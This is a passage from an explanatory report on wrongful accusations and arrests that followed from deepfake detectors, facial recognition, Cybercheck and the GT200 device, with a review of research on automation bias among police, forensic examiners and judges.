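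Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, described in WIRED in June 2021 how he and the researcher Henry Ajder showed the clip to forensic specialists and people who make deepfakes. Most doubted that it was a deepfake, though they weren't certain. Compression could explain the odd mouth movements, and detectors do badly on compressed video. The man's throat and chest also moved in time with his words, which would have been hard to fake. Gregory thought it more likely that the military had forced a real man to read a script.

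If so, the detector was wrong about the video, but the people who shared its result were right to distrust the confession. By calling the video a deepfake, though, they focused on the wrong problem. The military could answer that claim by producing Phyo Min Thein, whom it was holding, while a claim of coercion would have drawn attention to how it was treating him. In April 2022 a military court sentenced Suu Kyi to five years for taking the cash and gold.

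Defence lawyers can also make the mistake of relying on AI detectors. If a free website flags a client's recorded confession as AI-generated, the lawyer may be tempted to seek its exclusion. If the police then show that the recording is genuine, the judge may pay less attention to a well-founded complaint that officers beat the client.

### Two American prosecutions

Raffaela Spone's prosecution in Pennsylvania, described earlier, involved no detector. People made the proven errors, which were the public accusation and the charges based on the claim that images were doctored.

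The deepfake claim was discredited within about two months, partly because a reporter asked the officer how he knew, and readers could judge his answer, "naked eye," for themselves. A false positive from a detector would have given him what looked like laboratory evidence.

New Hampshire's first deepfake trial ended in acquittal. The state had charged Jaxen Cole, a social media influencer, with two felony counts of fraudulent use of deepfakes (Martin, *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*, September 2026). Sandle (2026), in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, linked the verdict to the difficulty of proving that content is AI-generated when synthetic media looks almost real.

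That difficulty is real, but the acquittal alone doesn't show that it decided this case. The New Hampshire offence covers knowingly making or sharing a deepfake of an identifiable person in order to embarrass, harass, defame or otherwise harm them. Jurors who were certain that a clip was AI-made would still have had to acquit if they doubted that the defendant knew it or meant harm. Because jurors give no reasons, the verdict doesn't establish that any of the material was genuine either. The case should therefore be counted as a failed deepfake prosecution rather than a detector error.

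### Arrests over alleged AI videos

Police in several countries have arrested or pursued people over alleged AI content, and in most of the better-known cases nobody needed a detector. In November 2023, a clip circulated in India that appeared to show the actor Rashmika Mandanna in a lift. The original video soon turned up and proved the clip was fake, since it showed another woman, Zara Patel, in the same clothes making the same movements. Delhi police arrested a man in January 2024 after tracing accounts that had posted the clip.

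Indian police arrested several people during the 2024 election campaign over an edited clip that made the home minister, Amit Shah, seem to promise an end to job and education quotas for disadvantaged castes. The whole speech was on record, so anyone could see what the editor had cut. News reports and politicians sometimes called the clip a deepfake, but it was made with ordinary editing. An AI-content detector could have correctly reported that the clip wasn't AI-generated, even though it misrepresented Shah.

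In other cases the person who posts the image doesn't claim it is real. In December 2024 unidentified men abducted Billy Mwangi, a young Kenyan, after he shared a satirical AI-generated image of President William Ruto in a coffin. He came home two weeks later, and the police denied any involvement. This kind of abuse doesn't depend on whether detection works, since even a perfect detector would only confirm that the image was AI-generated.

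Clips of disputed events are more dangerous, because there may be no original to compare them with. The Delhi arrest of October 2026 was over such a clip, which showed somebody in police uniform misbehaving with a woman at a protest. The police don't seem to have published a technical basis for calling the video AI-generated. They may have good evidence, such as the account that first posted the clip or the generator's watermark. Unless they publish it, outsiders can't tell whether the arrest was wrongful.

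Published accounts of arrests in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Nigeria and Thailand don't seem to include a documented detector error either. Police there may still use detectors, because a press statement that "technical analysis" found a video to be fake could refer to a forensic laboratory, a free website or a chatbot.

### Why the public record is so thin

The details of the Duque case are public because Colombia's Supreme Court publishes its orders, and the judges named both tools and copied much of the disputed text into the order. If any of these were missing, there would be little to examine. An ordinary bail decision may never be published, and a police summary can give the conclusion without naming the software that produced it.

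Proving the error is even harder, because somebody has to establish that the flagged item is genuine, and most people can't do that for a phone clip of a street scene. The 2019 filing was an exception because of its date. Worldwide publicity helped in Spone's case. Experts have examined the Myanmar video far more closely than any ordinary exhibit, and can still say only that it is probably genuine.

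Other errors stay hidden because an alibi video is discarded or the defendant pleads guilty before the court reaches a judgment. Prosecutors who drop a weak case rarely announce that the software was wrong, and an acquitted defendant may never learn whether the jury doubted the detector or something else.

If each wrongful use of a detector had a 1 percent chance of becoming public, there would be about a 37 percent chance that none of a hundred such errors was known. The 1 percent is an invented figure, and the lack of known cases could equally mean that police seldom use detectors or use them only as leads. Wrongful arrests from face matching come to light more easily because the arrested person can sometimes prove they were somewhere else. Someone accused of faking a video usually has to prove the video is real, often without the phone that recorded it.

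## What do facial recognition and other forensic tools show?

Police have run face searches since the early 2000s, long before anyone sold a deepfake detector. Lawsuits and news reports describe some of the resulting wrongful arrests in enough detail to trace how a false positive led to jail. The software may return the wrong face, the list of wanted people may contain a mistake, or officers may act on a match without checking it. Most of the known cases involve more than one of these errors.

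### How a face search works

Facial recognition software converts a face into a few hundred numbers, chosen so that two photos of the same person give similar numbers. To identify an unknown face, it compares those numbers with the ones for every photo in a database, such as mugshots or driving licences, and scores each photo for similarity. It then lists the highest-scoring photos in order for an examiner to look through. Some systems show only photos that score above a threshold. Others return the top 20 or 50 whatever their scores, so if the culprit isn't in the database, they still produce a full list, made up entirely of the wrong people.

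The examiner's choice matters as much as the software's ranking. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a shop theft he didn't commit. According to court papers, his old licence photo ranked ninth among 243 candidates, so the software had rated eight other faces as more similar to the thief's.

The chance of a false match grows with the size of the database. Suppose the software wrongly puts two different people above the threshold once in a million comparisons. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match among N photos of other people is:

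1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

| Photos in the database | Chance of at least one false match | False matches expected |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000,000 | almost 100% | 10 |

A larger database is more likely to contain the culprit, but it is also more likely to contain someone who looks so much like the culprit that a human examiner will also confuse the two. A vendor can compensate by raising the match threshold, but the system will then miss more true matches.

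In 2019 the US standards agency NIST found that many facial recognition algorithms produced 10 to 100 times more false matches for some groups of people than for others. Rates were high for people from West and East Africa and East Asia. Some of the most accurate algorithms showed much smaller differences.

A match score measures how alike two images are on the vendor's own scale, and it is easy to misread in the same way as a detector's "98 percent AI". In two US cases, systems gave high scores to the wrong man. A Florida system flagged Robert Dillon as a "93 percent match", according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. Police in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger after a camera system returned a "100 percent match" with a trespasser, according to Wilkins's *Man Suing City After AI Camera Flags Him For Wrongful Arrest*.

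### How a lead becomes an identification

In December 2019 and January 2020, somebody impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent an image from the security footage to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with the name and photo of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland. This account comes from Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial recognition technology*. Both work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents Williams.

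The investigator told police in the first county that facial recognition software had identified Williams, but not who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties learned only that somebody had "recognized" the suspect as Williams, and that she was already a suspect in the first county. A single search by an unknown person therefore looked like two separate pieces of evidence.

The detectives compared the photos, thought the two women looked alike and obtained arrest warrants. According to Yu and Wessler, the detectives concealed the face search from the court. Williams spent six months in jail, first in Oklahoma and then in two of the Maryland counties.

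The detectives' comparison added very little, because the software had picked Williams for resembling the suspect. In experiments, people also shift their judgement towards a match that a computer has already suggested. A photo lineup has the same weakness. Officers show a witness the candidate's photo among photos of people who aren't suspects, and ask the witness to pick out the culprit. If only the candidate looks like the culprit, the witness will naturally choose the candidate. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such lineups.

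A hypothetical example shows how much weaker a lineup identification is when the innocent suspect is a lookalike. If witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60 percent of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10 percent of the time, a pick has a likelihood ratio of 6. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom witnesses pick 40 percent of the time, the ratio drops to 1.5. A court that treats the lineup as independent confirmation of a facial recognition match will think the case is far stronger than it is.

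Many police forces tell officers that a facial recognition match is only a lead. Wessler (2024), in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, argues that such warnings don't work because the extra steps officers take can make an unreliable match seem more reliable. Under the settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit, Detroit police may no longer request a warrant based only on a face match and a photo lineup.

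A Kentucky lawsuit concerns a detective who allegedly ignored this warning. Alain Vizcay Osorio was arrested for check fraud in 2024 after a face recognition match, though his complaint says that the police department in Florence, Kentucky, treats such matches only as leads. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit against the detective, Ryan Kilmer. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge also saw good reason to believe that Kilmer wouldn't have got a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the court hasn't yet decided whether he is liable.

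### The American count

The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition Match* (10 June 2026) counts 15 people known to have been wrongly arrested in the United States after a false face match. Its list of the states whose police made these arrests doesn't include Kentucky or Texas, so the count seems to leave out Osorio and a 61-year-old man arrested for a 2022 robbery at a Houston sunglasses shop. The 61-year-old was on the other side of the country at the time and says he was assaulted in jail, according to The Star's *Man assaulted in jail after AI technology wrongfully identifies him in robbery* (2024). If both men's accounts are right, the total is at least 17.

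The count of known wrongful arrests rose from seven in April 2024 to eight in January 2025, but a higher count doesn't necessarily mean police are making more errors, since cases can take years to be recorded. Kimberlee Williams was arrested in 2021 but added to the ACLU's list only in 2026. The OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) notes that the full extent is unknown because police have few duties to disclose facial recognition searches. Some entries are also disputed. A New York police spokesman denied that the force had made false arrests based on face matches, according to Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics*, while public defenders there described another case, from 2022, in which a man was detained for a month.

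The count shows what officers left unchecked. It can't give an error rate or show that face search does more harm than good, because nobody knows how many searches police ran over the same years or how many led to the right person.

Police could often have caught the mistake by comparing the person with the suspect or checking other evidence. Michael Oliver, arrested in Detroit, had tattoos covering his arms, and the suspect didn't. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and the suspect wasn't visibly pregnant. Trevis Williams, arrested in New York, was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the man police wanted. That man was an Amazon delivery driver, but police didn't ask Amazon about him. In New Jersey, officers arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

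In other cases, officers never asked whether the suspect could have been in the state where the crime took place. Kimberlee Williams, for example, had social media posts tagged to Oklahoma. One of the fraudulent checks also named a payee unconnected to the accounts, and nobody followed up on the name.

Dillon's case is worse, because police had already collected evidence in his favour. They suspected him of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. According to the ACLU, an employee had said that the culprit was a regular customer, and a search of licence plate cameras had not found Dillon's car nearby. Police left both facts out of their warrant application.

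In the case of Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, police may have run a face search on a photo of someone other than the culprit. A woman had used a fake ID in a series of bank thefts around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator searched for the face on the ID, and the software returned Lipps's social media picture as a possible lead, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). The photo on a fake ID may not show the person carrying it, so even a correct match could have led police to the wrong woman. Lipps's complaint says that she looked nothing like the thief in the surveillance footage.

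She was in custody from July 2025 until Christmas Eve, part of that time over alleged probation violations in an unrelated Tennessee matter. In North Dakota, she couldn't pay a $100,000 bond. Fargo's police chief at the time admitted errors in the investigation, as Ratanpal (2026) reported in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*.

### Buenos Aires: the wrong number in a database

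In April 2019 Buenos Aires began comparing live camera footage with a national list of fugitives. Police soon stopped Guillermo Ibarrola in the city's Retiro railway station and held him for six days over an armed robbery in Bahía Blanca, a city 600 kilometres away that he had never visited. Another man with the same name had committed the robbery, and somebody had entered the wrong ID number in the list, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *The Twisted Eye in the Sky Over Buenos Aires* (2023).

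The system took its photos from the national civil registry, so the wrong ID number apparently brought up the wrong man's photo. The software then correctly matched his face to that photo, so a test of its accuracy would have counted this as a success.

By the end of October 2019, police had brought 1,648 people before the courts because of the system. Canal Abierto's *Revés judicial para el Gran Hermano porteño* (2023) reports that 141 of them, about 8.6 percent, had no warrant against them. The courts presumably did want the other 91 percent, which is the best argument for the system. The city's former security minister said they included rapists and murderers.

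The city blamed the 141 errors on mistakes in the fugitive list and said there had been no false positives since it adjusted the system in September 2019, according to *Observatorio de Derecho Informatico Argentino O.D.I.A. sobre otros procesos incidentales* (2022), an interim court decision. This explanation has some support, since officials cut the list from 46,000 entries to 33,000 when they cleaned it up in 2020, according to Amnesty International (2026). But the software was proprietary and had no independent audit, so nobody outside the city could check how many of the errors the software caused.

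The system's opponents also used a weak statistic. They divided the 1,648 people by 3,059 alerts and concluded that the system was right 53.87 percent of the time. The count of alerts stops in mid-August, eleven weeks before the count of people, so the two shouldn't be compared. An alert that led to no detention may also have been correct, if the person got away.

Court-appointed experts later found 15,459 people in the system who weren't on the fugitive list. City law forbids including them without a court order, as set out in Judge Elena Liberatori's ruling in *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA sobre amparo* (2022). The experts also found 356 manual deletions, which had removed the logs that would have shown whose data was deleted. An alert on one of the people wrongly included could have identified them correctly and still given police no legal reason to stop them.

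A judge suspended the system in April 2022, although city officials told La Nación that it had been off since the start of the pandemic because masks stopped it from working. Liberatori declared its use unconstitutional that September. The appeal court agreed in April 2023 and ruled that the city could switch the system back on only if it had working oversight bodies, investigated whether the system affects some groups more than others, and informed the public about how it operates. The source for these conditions is *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the unconstitutionality* (2023), by CELS, a human rights organisation that was one of the claimants. The system was still off when Amnesty International wrote its 2026 report.

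None of the three conditions directly requires the city to correct the fugitive list, the error that put Ibarrola in a cell.

### India and Brazil

In 2022 Delhi police told the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, that they treated face matches above 80 percent similarity as positive results and those below 80 percent as false positives that needed corroborating evidence. This misuses the term "false positive", since nobody knows whether a match is false until someone checks it. It also leaves people with low scores under suspicion and implies that high scores need less support. The 80 percent threshold is arbitrary because police gave no test showing how often a match at that score identifies the wrong person.

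Delhi police used face recognition after the riots of February 2020, and the home minister told parliament that it had identified more than 1,100 people. There is no public count of how many of those matches were wrong.

It seems unclear whether facial recognition led police to Mohammed Khadeer, whose death campaigners often cite as an error by the technology. Police in Medak, in the state of Telangana, picked up the labourer in January 2023 on suspicion of snatching a gold chain, because he resembled a man in security footage. He said that officers tortured him, and he died in hospital in February. Telangana's police had face recognition software, but an officer could equally have judged the resemblance by eye, and no published record seems to settle the question. The alleged torture would be a crime by police in either case.

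Brazil has clearer examples of software errors. In July 2019 Rio de Janeiro's police detained a woman in Copacabana after facial recognition software matched her to someone wanted for murder. The match was wrong, and the wanted list was out of date, because the woman police were looking for was already in prison. In April 2024 police in Aracaju pulled João Antônio Trindade Bastos, a personal trainer, out of the crowd at a football final over another false match. He described the incident on social media, and the state government suspended the system.

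A festival in Feira de Santana, Bahia, shows why such errors are hard to avoid when police scan crowds. Over four days in 2019, cameras captured about 1.3 million faces and produced 903 alerts, which led to 18 served warrants and 15 arrests. Even if all the other alerts were false, the system wrongly flagged fewer than one face in 1,400. But more than 96 percent of its alerts led to no served warrant or arrest, because wanted people were rare in the crowd.

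Amnesty International reports that Brazilian authorities present the arrests at such events as successes, while human rights groups warn of systematic misidentification, particularly of Black and Indigenous people. Both could be right, since the same technology can lead to correct arrests and still systematically misidentify people.

### Cybercheck

Face search at least leaves two photos that a defence lawyer can compare. Cybercheck, a product of the Canadian company Global Intelligence, gave American prosecutors much less to examine. The company said its machine-learning software searched public online data, built a "cyber profile" of a suspect, and worked out when the suspect's devices had been near a crime scene. WIRED reported in October 2024 that hundreds of police agencies had used it. Experts told the magazine that public sources don't contain the data needed to place a phone near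 a particular wireless device on a past date.

In a murder case in Akron, Ohio, a Cybercheck report placed the suspect, Phillip Mendoza, at the scene on 20 August 2020, according to WIRED, but the shooting was on 2 August. A second report gave the correct date and was otherwise the same. A typing error could explain this, but so could a system whose output had no connection to where Mendoza was. The company didn't provide the underlying data that would have shown which explanation was right.

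Prosecutors in several cases withdrew Cybercheck reports after defence lawyers demanded the software's code or its supporting data. In other cases, juries heard the evidence and convicted. Those defendants may be guilty, since there was other evidence against them, and nobody has published a proven false positive from the tool. But its error rate is unknown, so juries should not have heard its results, especially where the law presumes that a computer works properly.

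### The GT200

The British company Global Technical sold the GT200 as a detector of explosives and drugs, but it was a plastic handle with a swinging antenna and no working electronics. Thai security forces bought hundreds. Soldiers pointed it at houses and people in Thailand's southern provinces, where there is an armed insurgency, and human rights groups reported that soldiers detained villagers because the antenna had swung towards them.

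In February 2010 Thai government scientists hid explosive in one of four containers and asked operators to find it with a detection device. No one present knew where it was. The operators succeeded in 4 of 20 trials. Guessing would have given about 5 successes, and would do this badly or worse about 41 percent of the time. Although the test was small, a device that was right 90 percent of the time would practically never score 4 out of 20, and the result rules out a success rate much above 44 percent.

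The GT200 case doesn't show how often AI tools err. Face search and the best detectors work far better than chance. But the case does show that a security force can detain people based on a device that nobody has properly tested, and that a cheap blind test can expose a useless device in a day. Some of the free video detectors described earlier would also fail such a test.

### Who found the errors

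| Case | What exposed the error | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Angela Lipps, Fargo | Bank records placing her in Tennessee | Lipps and her lawyer |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio, Kentucky | Proof that he wasn't at the bank | Osorio |
| Guillermo Ibarrola, Buenos Aires | The wanted man was a different, slightly older Ibarrola | A prosecutor in Bahía Blanca |
| 15,459 people wrongly loaded, Buenos Aires | A forensic search of the ministry's computers | Police computer experts, on a judge's order |
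| Cybercheck, Akron | Two nearly identical reports with different dates | The defence and journalists |
| GT200, Thailand | A blind test | Government scientists |

Lipps and Osorio had to prove where they had been, which police could have checked before arresting them. Lipps could do so because her bank kept records of her spending, but a labourer paid in cash may have no such records.

Ibarrola did not need to prove an alibi because an official compared him with the man named in the file. The comparison took minutes, by his account, but happened only after six days and a 600-kilometre journey. Soon after Judge Andrés Gallardo ordered the computer search in Buenos Aires, the city had him removed from the case for alleged bias.

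Thailand tested the GT200 after British authorities began investigating a similar device and after bombs exploded in October 2009 in places where soldiers had used the GT200 and found nothing. The explosions showed that the device gave false negatives. Villagers whom it had wrongly implicated had also complained, but they had nothing as clear as an explosion to show that it was wrong.

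## Why do investigators and judges defer to a machine's result?

Several of the wrongful arrests in the previous section went ahead even though something in plain view, such as a pregnancy or tattooed arms, contradicted the face match. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it, may explain some of them. It leads to two kinds of mistake, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and errors of omission. An officer who arrests someone because of a wrong flag makes an error of commission. It is an error of omission if a detector passes a cloned voice message as genuine and the officer therefore never asks for the phone it came from.

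*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* also distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people follow a machine without looking at evidence within easy reach, from strong automation bias, in which they follow it despite knowing of that evidence. The New York officers who didn't ask Amazon about its delivery driver fit the weak form. The Detroit police who arrested Porcha Woodruff despite her pregnancy seem closer to the strong form, though nobody has established what they were thinking.

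Two other biases can produce the same arrest. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Contextual bias occurs when information that should be irrelevant changes an expert's judgement. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17 percent of their own earlier decisions about the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

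An officer who follows software that is right 99 times in 100 on similar files, and who makes the obvious checks, has acted reasonably, not out of bias, even when the software turns out to be wrong. But the officer's review is useful only to the extent that people follow the tool less often when it is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 77 percent of participants adopted an AI model's suggestion when it was right, and 61 percent when it was wrong. A person's agreement therefore multiplied the odds that the model was right by only about 1.3 (0.77 ÷ 0.61). The questions weren't forensic, and the model had low confidence on them. But if officers behave similarly, an officer's confirmation adds very little evidence that the result is correct.

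### Experts are swayed too

When police have a fingerprint from a crime scene, a computer compares it with millions on file and returns a ranked list of similar prints. In the best-known experiment, in 2012, Itiel Dror and colleagues gave 23 working fingerprint examiners a total of 3,680 such lists, with 15 candidates each, as part of their normal casework. The researchers had changed the position of the matching print, and this affected how often examiners wrongly ruled it out or called it inconclusive. Examiners were also more likely to declare a false match with a print near the top, even when the true match was further down the same list.

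*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study of how much wrong AI suggestions affect radiologists. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent, and even the most experienced readers' fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

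For face matching, the evidence comes mostly from volunteers and is more mixed than people often suggest. In three experiments reported in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018), people compared faces less accurately when an on-screen label wrongly marked a pair as the same person or as different people. Stewart and Kukucka then tested the effect of scores by showing 149 Americans, recruited online, a robber's face from a surveillance camera beside three candidates whom a search had supposedly returned. None was the robber. Each candidate had a randomly assigned "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84.

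Participants rated the candidate with a score of 98 as looking most like the robber, at 4.21 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.58 for the candidate with a 90 and 3.20 for the one with an 84. But the scores made no difference to whom they accused. Of the 110 people who accused someone, about a third chose each candidate.

Biographical notes, also assigned at random, had a much larger effect in the study's other task. Of the 84 people who picked a candidate there, 51 percent chose the man whose note mentioned convictions for similar crimes, and 23 percent chose the man whose note mentioned Coast Guard service. The two tasks are hard to compare because the faces were all Black in this one and all white in the score task, and most participants were white. Participants also did badly on an attention check. Still, the study is better evidence that a criminal record can get an innocent person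 accused than that a high score can.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. All four tested experts on tasks like the ones they do at work, while many of the other studies used paid online workers, who have a reason to finish quickly and no stake in the answer. This is a good reason to expect weaker automation bias among trained examiners, though Dror's and Dratsch's results show that it can still occur. Many police users aren't trained examiners, however. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government finding that only 5 percent of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it.

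### A detector report changes how people read

The closest test of an AI-content detector used teachers. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, gave 214 university teachers the same Chinese course paper with a report from an invented detector. The report put the AI content at either 7 or 87 percent. In half the reports, four conventional-sounding sentences appeared in red with a prompt to review them. The teachers' average ratings were:

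| Report shown | Likelihood that AI wrote it (1–7) | Mark (0–100) | Logical structure (1–7) | Intention to question the student or demand changes (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7%, no red | 2.2 | 73.3 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| 7%, red | 2.9 | 71.9 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| 87%, no red | 5.9 | 60.6 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 87%, red | 6.4 | 51.6 | 2.9 | 5.7 |

A teacher who trusts the detector should think AI authorship more likely after seeing 87 percent, and may reasonably mark the paper down for it. But the argument was equally well organised in all four groups, so the lower ratings for logical structure mean the score changed how teachers judged the text itself. The red sentences lowered the mark by another nine points when the score was high, and hardly at all when it was low. An investigator who reads a flagged confession may likewise start to find ordinary phrases suspicious and record them as separate signs of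 AI writing.

The experiment used one paper and two extreme percentages, and it measured what teachers said they would do. Only 16 of them had used such a tool before. No published experiment seems to have given an AI-content detector's report to police officers, prosecutors, judges or jurors. A College of Policing page from July 2026, *AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts*, described an experiment on a related question that was still recruiting.

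### Officers follow the machine when it agrees with them

Research on police officers suggests that they don't simply obey software. In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch officers descriptions of a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape routes, and the officers chose where to help seal off the area. They trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional judgement and distrusted the others, which Selten and colleagues call confirmation bias.

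Judges also overrule software often. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews a trial of a pretrial risk score in which judges followed its recommendations 70 percent of the time, though they may have made many of those decisions anyway. In a laboratory study the paper describes, participants changed only 7 percent of their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice.

People may be especially unwilling to accept an accusation from a machine. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 online volunteers to judge whether written statements were true, with help from a fictitious lie detector. The more confident the software was, the more the volunteers departed from its answer, especially when it called a statement a lie. An earlier study that they describe found something more worrying for criminal cases. People who chose to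 consult a lie-detection algorithm were more likely to follow its accusations than people whom the researchers simply showed its output. (Those who chose to consult it may have been more suspicious already.)

Officers usually choose to run a clip through a detector because a complainant says it is fake. If an officer already believes the complainant, Selten's results suggest they will trust a result of "fake" and doubt a result of "real". A false positive is then most dangerous when it supports the police theory, and the officer is most likely to reject a correct result when it favours the accused. Automation bias can't explain that rejection, so warnings against trusting machines too much won't prevent it.

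### What a police station adds

Nobody seems to have measured how these pressures combine in a real station, but there is some evidence about each:

- **Workload.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Checking a detector's flag against the original phone takes far more effort than copying the label. The evidence on time pressure itself is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology.
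- **An exact number.** A score looks like a measurement even when nobody knows its error rate, and the teachers' ratings show how strongly an exact percentage can change an opinion.
- **An official supplier.** Loconte's volunteers followed a tool more when they believed it was 89 percent accurate than when they believed it was 54 percent accurate. People with favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer errors in the 2,784-person experiment. A tool that arrives from the ministry with a vendor's claim of 99 percent accuracy will probably get similar trust, though that is an inference.
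- **Pressure for an arrest.** Suspicion spreads from one step of a case to the next. *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence* describes Dror's finding that small biases early in an investigation can "snowball" into much larger errors.

Lack of feedback may be the most important reason. People normally learn to ignore a machine that gives false alarms, but an officer can learn this only by finding out that an alarm was false, which seldom happens. Dratsch's radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the wrong ones began. An officer who never hears about errors may come to believe that the tool has been right hundreds of times. Even the errors that do surface may be too rare to make officers wary. The ACLU argues that errors in AI-drafted police reports are just rare enough to make officers complacent.

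### Remedies that researchers have tested

Showing people a machine's verdict without its score can bias their judgment further and make them overconfident. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, showed people pairs of photos along with the real output of a very accurate face recognition system. In 10 percent of the pairs, the photos showed different people. Participants were equally accurate whether they saw the system's similarity score or just its verdict, but with only the verdict they leaned further towards "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. A police report that replaces "0.91 on one frame" with "AI-generated" also leaves its readers with only the verdict.

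Stewart and Kukucka therefore recommend hiding scores and ranks from examiners and showing them the candidates in random order, at least until they have recorded their own decision. They also suggest adding faces of people who can't be guilty, such as someone who died before the crime, so that a careless examiner's mistakes will show. A laboratory could do the same with detectors by mixing known genuine clips in with the disputed one. Stewart and Kukucka didn't test these safeguards, but *Trusting the Tool* reports that making people decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance.

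*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test of independent judgement, reanalysed more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, one of them about deepfakes. In the method it tested, a person and an AI system judge each case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than letting one person decide after seeing the AI's advice.

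The method was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77 percent of cases. When the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice. People who had already formed a different view rejected wrong advice 80 percent of the time, but the tiebreaker, judging alone, rejected it only 47 percent of the time, because people and the AI tend to find the same cases difficult. The method recognised true negatives more often in only half of the datasets, so police shouldn't adopt it in the hope of fewer false accusations.

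A stricter rule would treat any disagreement between the detector and a human viewer as no finding. Suppose the hypothetical detector from earlier, which flags 5 percent of genuine items and 90 percent of fakes, is paired with a separate viewer who makes errors as often as the lay people Tan and colleagues tested. If the detector's and viewer's errors are independent, both would flag only 1.8 percent of genuine photos, but they would also both flag only 59 percent of fakes. The viewer's agreement multiplies the odds that the photo is fake by about 1.8, which is modest but more than the 1.3 for people who had seen the AI's answer first.

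A second examiner's check is independent only if they don't know the first examiner's conclusion. In 2004 the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, after a computer search suggested his fingerprint as a match for one connected to the Madrid train bombings. Other examiners who knew of the first identification agreed with it. Spanish police then matched the print to another man.

Explaining a machine's result to its users has mostly not helped. In Selten's experiment, explanations made no difference to the Dutch officers' trust. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested text, pictures and both together on 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 lay people, using a mock system that predicted crime locations. The combination made the officers trust the system more without improving their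 decisions. Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, are similarly cautious about explanations in law enforcement. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations do help when they make the answer easy to verify. A link to the original video would do that, unlike a coloured patch over somebody's mouth.

The evidence for training and feedback is also weak. The University of Queensland's *Will AI tools make better police officers?* (2026) recommends teaching officers to question AI output regularly, which seems sensible. But in *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), people judged videos, learned which of their answers were wrong, and then judged the same videos again. Their accuracy rose from 63.3 to 68.0 percent on one collection and from 59.5 to 68.2 percent on another. Nearly all of the gain came from catching more fakes. They still called real videos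 fake about as often as before and remained overconfident.

Careful wording in court may do little to change how jurors treat forensic evidence. *Mock juror perceptions of forensics* reports two experiments on testimony that linked a bullet to the defendant's gun. Softer wording barely changed jurors' decisions unless the expert went as far as saying only that the gun could not be excluded, and cross-examination had no apparent effect. But jurors trust some techniques less than others. *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence* (Garrett, Crozier and Grady, 2020) reports a survey of 897 online mock jurors in which the odds of a guilty verdict were about seven times higher for fingerprint evidence than for a new voice comparison method. Jurors might be similarly sceptical of an AI detector, at least while it is unfamiliar.

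### Would people do better alone?

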